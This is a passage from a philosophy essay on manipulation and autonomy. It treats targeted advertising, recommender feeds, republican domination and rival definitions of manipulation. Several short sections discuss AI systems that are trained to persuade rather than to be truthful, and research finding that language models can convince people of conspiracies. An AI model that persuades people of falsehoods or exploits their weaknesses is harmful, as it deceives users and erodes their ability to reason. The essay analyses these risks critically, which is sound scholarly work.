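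This reasoning is hard to apply to a manipulator. Allie earns her profit whether or not anyone dies, so when the risk is lower, she accepts less expected harm for the same gain. But the campaign gains a vote only if it manipulates someone, so halving the chance of success halves both the expected gain and the expected harm, and their ratio stays the same. Whether the chance is 80% or 0.5%, a campaign that knowingly goes ahead shows that it values a vote above the voter's judgement.

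Lazar extends his view to intentional killing. If Allie spins the barrel of a gun with 1,000 chambers and shoots Bruce dead, Lazar thinks she wrongs Bruce more if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one. He also argues from security. A person is insecure to the extent that other people leave it to luck whether they wrongfully harm her, and this reduces her control over her own life. This second argument suits the election better, because a campaign has little power over a voter who has a 99.5% chance of ignoring its advertisement.

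Lazar also considers a case in which Allie blows up a building that has an 80% chance of containing one of ten people, including Bruce. The chance that she will kill Bruce is only 8%, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as much as if he were the only person who might be inside, because what matters is the chance that she will kill some innocent person. He says he has no settled view on this, but if he is right, it counts against the argument about Ben, because a campaign that reaches 2 million people is practically certain to manipulate somebody. Benn and Lazar could reply that each advertisement is a separate attempt with its own small chance, whereas Allie blows up one building. But the campaign's managers made a single decision to run all the advertisements, and they made it because of their total effect.

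Very small risks do sometimes give the people exposed to them no grounds for complaint. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* uses the example of making toast, which slightly raises the risk that someone else will die in a fire. Nobody has a right that others not make toast. But the person making toast doesn't want a fire and would be horrified if one started.

Benn and Lazar therefore have good reason to say that the 1,990,000 voters who did not switch have only slight individual complaints. But the low odds of swaying any one voter are a poor excuse for influencing the 10,000 who did switch. Those 10,000 are hard to identify, because some voters change their minds in every election, and neither they nor the campaign can tell which of them would have switched anyway. A voter swayed by an advertisement may therefore never learn that she has a complaint, even if it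 is as good in principle as that of the pensioner in the earlier example, who can report the man who telephoned her.

### A hundred exposures

Similar arithmetic seems to show that a weak influence will eventually overcome almost anyone. Suppose a message has a 1% chance of changing a woman's mind each time she sees it. If the exposures are independent, the chance that she resists the first 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that she gives in by then is about 63%. At ten messages a day, she reaches 100 exposures in ten days.

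Benn and Lazar reject this calculation in a footnote. They argue that repeated exposures to an advertisement, unlike rolls of a die, are not independent. Someone who ignored it on Monday is probably the sort of person who will ignore it on Tuesday.

The assumption of independence makes an enormous difference. Consider three populations in which 1% of people change their minds the first time they see a message:

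| What happens after the first exposure | Share who have changed their minds after 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody else ever gives in, because only 1% were susceptible | 1% |
| Everyone left has the same 1% chance each time | 63% |
| Everyone left becomes easier to persuade, with the chance rising by 0.1 percentage points each time | More than 99% |

An experimenter who showed people the message once would get the same result in all three cases. A small effect on first exposure is therefore not evidence that the influence is harmless over a year, nor can we show that it is dangerous by multiplying that effect by the number of exposures.

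A sound account of cumulative influence has to describe the state in which each encounter leaves a person, including what she believes, whom she trusts and what she looks for next, and explain how that state alters the effect of the following encounter. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) takes this approach to conversations, tracking a person's beliefs from turn to turn.

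A man's newsfeed might often include videos of street crime. The first few don't change his opinion of his neighbours, but he stops walking to the shop after dark. He then meets fewer of the neighbours who might have reassured him, and by spring he has little recent experience to set against each new video. The later videos are more persuasive because of what the earlier ones led him to do. Their influence could also have weakened over time if he had grown bored with them or noticed that they all came from the same three cities.

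The account also has to compare this man with how he would have been with another feed, or none, because people change over the years whatever they watch. And it needs a way to tell a loss of autonomy from other changes. A hundred piano lessons also give a pupil new tastes, though each lesson has only a small effect. As in the debate about upbringing, the tests are whether she can recognise what has happened to her, question it and get away from it. Irving's nagging would fail the last test if Tonya could no longer face an evening of it and had stopped raising the subject of the job.

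Once we judge the whole course of influence, a company can hardly defend itself by pointing out that any single exposure was unlikely to work. If it planned 100 exposures and adjusted them according to how the user responded, it chose the cumulative effect it expected.

### People who were never targeted

Benn and Lazar argue that Automated Influence harms not only the people it targets but also everyone else, even when it fails. They cite evidence that people tend to think advertisers can sway others but not themselves. They use the example of the Cylons from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that look exactly like humans and that a central controller can reprogram at any time. Even if very few of a country's voters were Cylons, nobody could debate with a stranger in good faith, because any stranger might be one and therefore immune to argument.

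Citizens who believe that their opponents' opinions come from a newsfeed are in a similar position. They have a reason to stop listening, whether or not the belief is correct. Benn and Lazar therefore think it may not matter that some researchers doubt that "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they agree with, exist, since believing in them has much the same effect. They also object that only the companies know how well their influence works. They compare this to a contaminated water supply that only one private firm can test, where the firm keeps the results to itself.

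This argument is awkward for critics of technology, because if the belief that others are under remote control damages democracy, then people who exaggerate the power of advertisers contribute to the damage. The argument also describes two harms that are easy to confuse. The listener loses the chance to learn from people she has written off, and the speaker finds that others treat her sincere opinions as symptoms of remote control. The harm to the speaker concerns her autonomy in one important sense, because she loses some of her standing as a responsible person who can speak for herself, though she can still govern her life.

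More recently, Deller (2026) has argued in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that highly persuasive AI will weaken people's warrant for beliefs they form through argument. McKenna (2026) sets out the reasoning in a reply, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*. When developers train AI systems, they can easily tell when an argument has persuaded someone, but they often can't tell whether its conclusion is true. They are therefore more likely to succeed in making the systems persuasive than truthful. The systems will produce many arguments that persuade people of falsehoods or give them bad reasons, so an argument's persuasiveness will no longer be a sign that it is good.

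Philosophers call this kind of problem an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on one's evidence for a belief but not evidence that the belief is false. Deller compares the situation to the market for diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. In the 1990s manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which passes the same test, so the test stopped being useful. A customer with a real diamond now had less reason to believe that it was real, although the stone had not changed.

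The claim about persuasion and truth already has some support. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, and a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that the techniques that make AI most persuasive also make it less accurate.

McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks Deller has found the wrong cause. In his view, AI systems need only argue about as well as people do, while producing far more arguments, for every side of every question, than anyone could examine. The moissanite example supports him, since the quantity of moissanite on the market, rather than how well each stone passed, ruined the test. He also points out that intellectuals have always produced persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad. If it was still reasonable to learn from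 them, he thinks this is probably because good-looking arguments used to be slow and difficult to write. An experiment described in the newsletter *Believe Me* fits this view, since human debaters matched AI systems only when researchers held the systems to human length and speed.

But quantity is only part of the explanation. Suppose a reader used to meet 100 persuasive arguments a year, of which 80 were good. If AI systems add 1,000 more in the same proportion, an argument's persuasiveness is as reliable a sign of its quality as before. If only 300 of the new ones are good, then 380 out of 1,100 are, or about a third, and she should be much less confident in whatever persuades her. McKenna's explanation therefore works only if the extra arguments are worse on average, or if they overwhelm the reviewers, journalists and friends who used to weed out the bad ones. Both are plausible, but an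 increase in the number of arguments isn't enough to establish either.

The reader in this example might never use a chatbot. She could read an excellent article by a human expert and accept its true conclusion for the right reasons. If she can't tell that article from the mass of others, she has still lost some of her warrant for believing it. Becoming stubborn doesn't solve her problem either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI persuasion could spoil the very useful help AI might otherwise give people in finding out what is true, even if the persuasion changes nobody's mind. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the danger as a threat to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

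It would be strange to call this manipulation of the reader, since nobody tried to influence her. But it does affect her autonomy on any view that requires a person to live by reasons she can assess, because she now has fewer reasons she can trust. The same would be true if her town lost its only reliable newspaper.

### Power that nobody has used

The flood of arguments would come from many people with different aims, but those people would rely on the products of a few companies. In an earlier article, *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), McKenna gives this as the main reason to worry about persuasive AI. Those companies could come to dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that public discussion draws on. He thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well and promoted only conclusions they sincerely believed.

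Republican political philosophers call such power domination, and object to it even when nobody abuses it. Garnett took his point about the slave with the indifferent master from them. On Philip Pettit's version, as Lazar summarises it, a person is free when others do not interfere with her and would not do so even if their attitudes, or her own preferences, were different. If a company could bury one candidate's speeches on its platform a week before an election, but has never wanted to, the platform's users have only the first part of this freedom, because they depend on the company's goodwill.

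Republican theorists such as Pettit object to power that the people subject to it do not control. They accept a judge's power to send people to prison because she has to follow the law, give reasons and face an appeal. Accountability is therefore central to the argument, and a promise from the platform to behave well would not answer it.

Automated Influence has only a weak effect on each person, so it is odd to compare a company that uses it to a slave's master. A company with a 0.5% chance of changing a woman's vote has very little power over her, though it has much more over the electorate. She may still have a personal complaint, because whoever can choose the winner of an election can influence the laws under which she lives. But she would have the same complaint if the company had never shown her an advertisement.

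Philosophers also disagree about whether domination requires someone who dominates. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that the dominating party is always an agent, which can be a company or another group. On his view, social structures matter because they give agents their power. Alex Gourevitch, writing about the nineteenth-century American labour movement, defends a notion of structural domination. He argues that a worker without property may be free to leave any particular employer but must work for some employer because of how the law distributes property. Dorothea Gädeke takes a position between these in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). She denies that a mugger dominates someone just by catching him alone in a park. The mugger has only an opportunity, and she thinks domination depends on power that social norms and practices sustain.

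The dispute makes little difference for a large platform, which is a corporate agent with a great deal of power, so Pettit can object to it as readily as Gourevitch can. A market of fifty small platforms, none of which could affect an election, would be a harder case. Each shows its users frightening videos because they would otherwise leave for a competitor that does. The population ends up frightened, though no company wanted this or could change it by itself. Pettit would have to say that nobody dominates the users, while Gourevitch's reasoning suggests that the market does.

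Pettit's answer seems closer to what makes domination objectionable. A slave's life depends on what someone else happens to want, whereas the fifty companies have hardly any choice. But Pettit's answer leaves the republican with the same gap as Garnett's theory. Someone who wants to object to the fifty-platform market needs another reason, such as the fear itself or the lack of any way for users to change the arrangement together.

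### Autonomy or legitimacy

Benn and Lazar end by describing the problem as a crisis of legitimacy. Power is legitimate when those who hold it have the right to exercise it over the people subject to it. The companies' power grew out of private business, so only users' agreement could make it legitimate, and the argument about the one user in five shows that their agreement does little to justify it. Benn and Lazar call the situation an impasse. The obvious remedy is a central authority strong enough to hold every company to common standards, but they don't trust the companies with that role, and they think governments with access to everyone's digital life would be worse.

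McKenna is also pessimistic and suspects that regulation can't solve a problem of market domination. This is surprising, since competition law exists to deal with market domination, even if it often works slowly. Benn and Lazar's impasse may also be less complete than they suggest. Without reading anyone's messages itself, a government can require a company to let independent researchers measure its influence. That would at least let the public know what influence it is under.

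In one sense, the complaint about legitimacy is still about self-government. Benn and Lazar say that people lack collective autonomy in their digital lives. The electorate in the example has lost some control over its own decision to a campaign that exploited its weaknesses. This looks like manipulation by an agent with a plan, except that the victim is a group. It departs much less from the manipulation model than the market of fifty platforms does, since that market involves no plan.

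However, a policy can respect collective autonomy without respecting personal autonomy. Suppose an elected parliament, after an open debate, authorises a campaign that uses exaggerated fears to make smokers quit. If it reaches 2 million smokers and makes 0.5% of them quit, that is 10,000 people. The campaign has a good claim to legitimacy, and courts and voters can end it. Yet each of the 10,000 could complain that the government worked on her fears when it should have given her reasons, and parliament's approval doesn't resolve that complaint.

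Suppose a company with no such authority decides which political arguments the same people see. It selects only sound arguments, labels them honestly and influences people only by giving them reasons they can check. Its users may be reasoning better than before, but they would still be entitled to ask who gave the company the right to choose and what they could do if it started choosing differently.

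## Whether a wider definition of manipulation can cover unintended influence

Each of the fifty platforms showed alarming videos because people watched them, and none set out to frighten its users. A defender of the manipulation model could leave this kind of influence to other theories, or could argue that manipulation does not require anyone to intend such a result. The second answer needs a definition that covers the platforms but not every accident that impairs someone's judgement. The definition should also explain why manipulated people have grounds for complaint, since otherwise the model would cover more cases without serving its purpose.

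### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. On this definition, a psychiatrist would be manipulating people if he suspected they were depressed and advertised to them at the hours when he thought they felt worst. A doctor who puts her telephone number on a health website would not be manipulating its visitors, because they came looking for that sort of information.

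Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another example, Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She recognises the technique because she advises clients on it, but the advertisements still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

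Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide his strategy and failed. They argue that a person who knows someone is trying to influence her can take this into account when she decides. Zaire's knowledge doesn't seem to help her much, though she may know only that advertisers have targeted her, not how the advertisements affect her. The daughter's case is harder to explain, because her father hides nothing and his tactic would work just as well if he announced it.

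Klenk also argues that, under this definition, an influence stops counting as manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a car salesman manipulated a buyer would then depend partly on her luck, and governments might conclude that they should teach buyers to be more alert instead of restraining salesmen. This argument is weaker than the examples, because Susser and colleagues can still condemn a salesman for attempted manipulation without blaming buyers who fail to notice. The law can similarly punish a pickpocket for attempted theft if his victim grabs his wrist before he takes her purse.

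In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Deception is therefore trickery that targets beliefs, while a guilt trip produces more guilt than the situation warrants.

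On Noggle's view, the ideals that count are the influencer's own. A man who frightens his sister out of a flight by telling her that flying is deadly manipulates her if he knows that flying is safe, but not if he sincerely believes what he says. Others, such as Jason Hanna, think the emotion or belief must actually be faulty. Werner (2024) argues that a definition centred on the influencer cannot ignore whether his ideals are valid. This dispute matters for unintended influence because, as Graff points out, Noggle can leave the standards to the manipulator. Without a manipulator, somebody else has to decide which beliefs and emotions are faulty.

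The trickery account covers Irving's lie about the job but not his open nagging, which need not give Tonya a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

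Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging but not lying. Most defenders of the pressure account accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition combines pressure with deception, so that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on their supposed weakness. A combined definition covers more cases but doesn't identify what they have in common.

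Noggle offers an answer in his book *Manipulation* (2025). According to his Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. If Tonya gives in to the nagging while still thinking she ought to take the job, she makes the second kind of mistake.

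But pressure doesn't always work like this. Tonya might sensibly decide that the job isn't worth another month of arguments. Irving created that burden, but she has weighed it correctly. Noggle could deny that Irving manipulated her, but then the most effective nagging would not be manipulation. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation that his claim about akratic choice may not convince everyone.

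Noggle's Mistake Account might cover unintended influence, since people can cause mistakes without meaning to. If it requires someone to intend the mistake, though, it leaves out the fifty platforms. Without that requirement, it has to exclude a misprinted railway timetable in some other way, because the timetable also causes mistakes and it would be strange to say that it manipulates the passengers.

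### Recklessness, hidden motives and carelessness

Marcia Baron's account of manipulation does not require an intention to lead someone astray. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as a vice, the habit of steering other people too much, by the wrong means or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice is steering them too little, for example by letting a drunk friend drive home. In 2014 she proposed that a manipulator needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness". He intends to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it.

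A salesman who will use whatever closes the sale fits this description. He might cite a car's safety record to one customer and play on another's fear of looking poor. He must want the sale, but need not want anyone to reason badly. Baron adds that he need not be aware of this attitude.

Kate Manne takes the last point further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, and would be offended if anyone suggested it, but Manne still thinks her generosity is manipulative. Manne allows that people can manipulate others even while consciously intending not to. Her view also helps explain why small children can be manipulative, and why adults can be so out of habit. But she tentatively still requires a motive, even if Joan has hidden hers from herself. Manne's account therefore covers people who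 are unaware of their motives, but a ranking algorithm may have no mind, and so no motives.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. His definition has two parts:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second part concerns how he influences her, not whether he wants what is good for her. A father who knows vegetables are healthy may pretend the spoon is an aeroplane because his toddler won't listen to reasons. Klenk counts such pretence as manipulation and thinks it is often permissible, since his definition is not meant to imply that manipulation is wrong. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, he similarly warns that an AI system may use manipulative means even when it steers people towards healthier habits.

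The first part of the definition still requires an aim. In the blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), Klenk suggests looking for influence that is "non-accidental" instead of intentional. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to maximise engagement, and this explains its influence on viewers. People can therefore say, metaphorically, that the system wants them to stay on the site.

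If a function can replace an aim, defining manipulation as careless influence easily covers a newsfeed, but it also covers too much. A system trained only to increase viewing time takes no account of anyone's reasons. Suppose it shows a medical student an excellent lecture on the kidneys because she is likely to watch to the end. It is as careless as if it had shown her a conspiracy theory, so it manipulates her in both cases. Klenk can accept this result because he doesn't treat manipulation as bad by definition. But then a user who learns that her feed manipulates her still doesn't know whether she has lost anything. At most, she knows she was lucky to get the lecture, since the system would have shown her a conspiracy theory if she had been more likely to watch it.

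Klenk gives a separate account of what it is to be manipulated in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), a collection he edited with Fleur Jongepier. He proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. The injustice need not involve a manipulator, so a technology could manipulate someone without having a mind. An unjust norm might too, which would make this the widest of the definitions. The Deferential Wife might count as manipulated even though nobody tricked her.

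To apply this account to her, however, we must first decide whether her town treated her unjustly. Someone who admires the town's customs will say it didn't, and the argument will then be about the customs. Like Gibert, who explains wrongful manipulation by appeal to other rights, Klenk relies on another theory for most of the moral explanation.

### Influence that occurs because it works

In another chapter of the collection, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to rule out accidents without mentioning anyone's state of mind. In their first example, Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and anxiously steps around it. In their second, Daniel has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. He sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner, and is suddenly overcome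 with longing and wants to buy alcohol.

Both people end up with beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the relevant ideals. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone in roughly this way, typically against her interests, and her definition doesn't require an intention. It therefore seems to make the mud and the stranger manipulators. Pepp and colleagues respond by adding that an influence is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that effect on this person or on others like her.

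The fear that the mud causes in superstitious people doesn't explain why it is on the pavement, and the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the face looks as it does. But Joan probably wouldn't give her presents if they never made her relatives feel guilty. The condition can also apply to things without minds. If advertisers have copied a kind of jingle for decades because it makes people buy on impulse, that effect helps explain why such jingles are so common. A good teacher also meets the condition, since she explains things in a certain way because it works, so the condition has to be combined with an account of bad influence such as Barnhill's.

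Graff uses a story to show how the condition applies to a feed. One evening Alice opens a social network called Sharely, sees many photographs of her friends at parties, and grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two, for herself and her friend Brandon, although she only vaguely likes the band. Telos, the company that owns Sharely, has trained its algorithm to increase the time people spend on the site and the number of advertisements they click.

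The algorithm has shown many sequences of posts to many people. When a sequence led to clicks, training made the algorithm more likely to show similar sequences to similar users. Alice sees parties before tickets because this order has led people like her to click, especially in the evening. If it had put them off, she would probably have seen something else. The order's effect on these users therefore helps explain why the algorithm influences Alice this way, even if nobody at Telos has ever thought about people being lonely in the evening.

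In another version of the story, there is no advertisement. Brandon happens to message Alice while she feels dissatisfied to ask if she would like to go to the concert, and she agrees just as hastily. But Brandon didn't know how she felt and would have sent the same message at the same moment if she had been content. Her weak moment doesn't explain his message, so he hasn't manipulated her.

The condition doesn't excuse all friends. Suppose Alice always turns down Brandon's lunchtime invitations, and over the years he has drifted into writing late at night, when she tends to say yes. He has never asked himself why. If she says yes because she is tired or lonely, the timing of his messages now depends partly on their effect on a weakness of hers. Brandon has become rather like Joan and the algorithm, which also arrived at its timing by repeating what worked. The condition treats all three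 alike, which is a strength.

It is less suited to side effects. In the earlier example, a man's feed convinces him that his neighbours are dangerous. If frightened people watch for longer, the feed shows him videos of street crime partly because they frighten people, and the condition is met. But he may watch because the videos are exciting, and become afraid only later, when he thinks about walking to the shop. His fear then plays no part in explaining what the feed shows him, so it doesn't count as manipulation, even though he may be just as frightened.

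Pepp and colleagues suggest that social institutions such as marriage and child-rearing might also be manipulators. The norm that a good wife puts her husband first would be a candidate if it has survived because it makes wives obedient, for instance because husbands reward families who teach it to their daughters, but not if it survives only because children copy their parents. To find out which is true, we would need a history of the norm, and it is easy to invent a plausible one. Pepp and colleagues admit that their own stories about advertising and capitalism may be inaccurate or greatly oversimplified.

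They are also unsure whether their condition describes what people now mean by "manipulation", since people who call a machine manipulative may be speaking loosely, like a detective who says that a crime scene suggests a struggle. They prefer to ask what we need the concept for. One purpose is to find sources of bad influence that will keep producing it. Regulating streaks of mud would be useless, but a system that keeps its harmful features because they work will go on harming people. A regulator who used this concept would also not have to prove what anyone was thinking. These are good reasons to have a category for such systems, but not to think that everything in it is as objectionable as what Iago did.

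### Graff's alternative

Graff thinks the condition is an improvement but doubts that anyone can apply it to complex algorithms, because nobody can explain their individual outputs. He says Telos should not escape criticism just because its algorithm is too complicated to understand.

This objection is only partly convincing. We can know that training rewarded clicks without knowing why Alice saw one photograph before another, much as a breeder can explain why his dogs are tame without tracing the genes. But we often can't tell why a sequence got clicks. It may have exploited people's insecurity, or it may have reached people who like concerts and were glad to hear about one. Only the first would be manipulation, and we can't tell them apart from click rates alone.

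Graff is more worried about definitions that require intention. Telos's influence on Alice counts as manipulation under these definitions only if somebody has the required intention, and he considers three candidates.

The company might have the intention. But most philosophers who have analysed group intentions attribute them to individuals or reduce them to individuals' intentions. One could instead credit a company with whatever intention best explains its decisions and public statements. Graff replies that companies control their statements too carefully for this to be reliable, and that the statements are seldom specific enough. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice to app developers: "to maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app". This shows that Google wants developers to earn money, but not that it intends them to do so by manipulating anyone.

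Individual employees might have the intention, but the combined work of many people can have foreseeable effects that none of them could reasonably have foreseen alone. One team at Telos might choose the photographs, another might sell the advertisements, and a third might decide what the algorithm maximises. Each employee could then honestly deny intending what happened to Alice.

Finally, the algorithm might have the intention. Graff leaves this possibility aside because it is so controversial, and he thinks people who want to restrain social media companies should not base their argument on it.

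The argument shows that intentions are hard to establish, not that they are absent. If managers at Telos read a study showing that party photographs sell tickets by making people insecure, and then asked for more of them, it would be easy to say what they intended. The argument is also weaker against Baron than against Noggle or Susser and colleagues, because Baron's manipulator only has to aim at what he wants and be reckless about how he gets it. Telos openly wants clicks, so a critic would mainly have to show recklessness. It would still be unclear whether the aim belongs to the company or its staff, but the critic would not need to find someone who meant to exploit Alice's mood.

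Graff proposes setting manipulation aside and asking directly what happens to a user's autonomy. He names two conditions for an autonomous life but does not claim they are the only ones.

The first is the capacity to act for normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action. Suppose a man goes to a dentist because he believes she can stop his toothache. If she can, he is acting for a normative reason. If she bribed her way through dental school and can't treat him, he has a motive but only thinks he has a good reason. A false news story can mislead a voter in the same way. Heavy use of social media might also damage abilities people need to recognise good reasons, such as attention and memory.

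The second condition is that a person's decisions cohere with her own commitments and plans. Alice usually has good reasons for several ways of spending an evening, so acting for a good reason is not enough to make her the author of her life. Suppose she has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead makes little difference. But if Sharely finds her insecure every evening and shows her something sociable to do, she may never get far with French and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages. Even if each outing is reasonable, she could end up with a way of life she doesn't recognise as hers.

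The second condition explains why honesty may not be enough. Facebook tells users partly why they are seeing an advertisement. Sharely could go further and tell Alice that her activity suggests she would like to go out more. She might think this over, agree and buy the tickets for a good reason. But the message would still have reached her in a passing mood that made that reason seem stronger than her reasons for staying in.

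Graff's example of how this can wrong someone involves Noggle, who has argued that a person may describe starving children vividly to make a listener feel as sad as the facts warrant. Graff imagines that Noggle has only a little to give to charity and, after long thought, has chosen to give it to protect the natural environment. An acquaintance who knows this and describes the children anyway makes it harder for him to keep to his decision. Although an algorithm has no information about anyone's commitments, Graff argues that a company can predict trouble if its system detects users' moods from small signs, such as how they scroll, and exploits any mood that will produce a click.

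On his *autonomy risk view*, online influence is pro tanto wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. This is a standard of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos puts them at undue risk even if none of them develops cancer, or if some do and nobody can prove the cause. Alice therefore doesn't have to prove that Sharely changed any of her particular decisions.

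Nys and Engelen object that accounts like this assume people would have decided rationally if left alone, although chance features of their surroundings constantly lead them astray. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so he needs to show only that feeds make people substantially less autonomous than ordinary life does. He thinks they do, because they target individual weaknesses. His evidence is limited, as he acknowledges. He mentions an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, according to which the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless, though Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. He also cites research linking social media to low self-esteem, but calls the findings "somewhat inconclusive". A critic of a real platform would have to supply evidence of the risk that Graff assumes.

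### What the wider definitions gain and lose

The table applies each definition to six cases. "If intended" means that the case counts only if someone meant to have that effect.

| What makes the influence objectionable or manipulative | Irving's lie | Irving's open nagging | Feed sells Alice tickets | Feed leaves a man afraid as a side effect | Brandon's chance message | Norm learned from a whole town |
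|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | If intended | No | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes | No | If intended | No | No | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Induced mistake, intention required | Yes | If Tonya acts against her own judgement | If intended | No | No | No |
| Induced mistake, intention not required | Yes | If Tonya acts against her own judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the norm is mistaken |
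| An aim plus recklessness | Yes | Yes | If the company has the aim | No | No | No |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | If a function can replace an aim | No | No | Some parents, but not the norm |
| Bad influence that occurs because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | If the norm survives because of its effect |
| Avoidable risk to autonomy | Yes | If it wears Tonya down | Yes | If predictable | No | Only the parts that someone could stop |

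Pepp and colleagues come closest to what a defender of the manipulation model needs. Their condition covers the feed that sells Alice tickets, excludes Brandon's case, and does not require anyone to have intended anything. But it is doubtful whether "manipulation" keeps its moral force when it covers so much. Noggle observes in the encyclopedia that the more widely philosophers define manipulation, the less plausible it is to presume that it is wrong. Cohen's ordinary morning is an extreme example, in which even a smile at the landlord counts as manipulation.

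Tonya has two complaints about Irving's lie. The first is that she made an important decision on bad grounds. The second, which Renzo emphasises, is that Irving used her judgement as a tool for getting his way. Alice can make the first complaint about her feed. She can make the second only if someone at Telos was using her, or if a company can use people through a system whose workings nobody there has examined. A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention covers the first complaint but doesn't settle whether Alice can make the second. So even if her feed manipulated her, it may be a mistake to blame Telos as we would blame Irving.

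Barnhill suggests a way around this difficulty. When people call an online practice manipulative, she says, philosophers should find out which feature of it troubles those people and ask whether that feature is bad. This is sensible advice for anyone writing rules for newsfeeds, because the strength of Alice's complaint about her mood doesn't depend on how we define manipulation.

Graff follows much the same advice, and his view covers the frightened man whom Pepp and colleagues leave out. If Telos could have predicted and prevented the fear, it doesn't matter that the fear was a side effect. But his comparison with a collapsing building leaves out the benefit to Telos, which their condition captures. A negligent landlord gains nothing when the roof falls in, whereas Telos earns money when Alice's insecurity gets the better of her, and its algorithm has learned to make such moments more common.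 That seems worse than neglect, even if nobody planned it. The two proposals work better together, because Pepp and colleagues' condition identifies influence that takes advantage of people's weaknesses and Graff's view covers the harm it does as a side effect.

Graff's first requirement also needs some limit. A city with excellent concerts predictably tempts Alice away from her French every week too, and its promoters could choose not to advertise them. He can reply that this risk is small or that benefits outweigh it, since he claims only that risky influence is pro tanto wrongful. But people who call a landlord negligent usually mean that he failed to take reasonable care, not just that he could have done otherwise. Graff says that Telos knew or should have known of the danger and took no steps to prevent it, which is closer to this ordinary idea of negligence than his official definition.

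The requirement that the influencer could refrain is a bigger problem when nobody is in control. Any of the fifty platforms could change its ranking, but its users would move to the others and be just as frightened. If a platform counts as able to refrain whatever the consequences, all fifty act wrongly, although none could improve matters alone. If it counts as able to refrain only when it could reasonably be expected to, perhaps none of them acts wrongly, and the view gives no grounds for objecting to a market that frightens everyone.

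The childhood norm is harder still. Each parent could refrain from a small part of the influence, but nobody could refrain from the whole.

Graff could keep this requirement for deciding who acted wrongly and drop it when asking whether someone has lost autonomy. His two conditions allow this, because they describe Alice and not Telos. But they don't settle what to say about the Deferential Wife. She easily passes the test of coherence, since moving house for her husband's career fits her plan of life. Whether she acts for normative reasons is less clear, because she may have excellent reasons to defer if such reasons come from what she would want after rational deliberation, but may not if some things are worth wanting whatever a person desires. Graff deliberately takes no side between these views. He mentions the Deferential Wife as someone whose upbringing a theory of autonomy should give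 grounds for criticising, but his own theory gives none until he takes a side.

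## Whether it matters that someone intended the influence

Graff can ask what has happened to Alice's autonomy without asking what anyone at Telos intended. This makes sense only if a person can lose autonomy when nobody is trying to take it from her, which is the point philosophers in this debate disagree about most sharply. One test is to keep everything about the person the same and change only the source of the influence.

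### Stalin's skis

Tom Dougherty, who writes on consent, devised two cases that differ in whether someone intended the influence. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney is unwilling to store anything a dictator has owned. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet about the skis' history so that Courtney will agree. In the other, neither woman knows who owned them. Courtney has the same beliefs in both versions, says the same words and ends up with the same skis in her attic.

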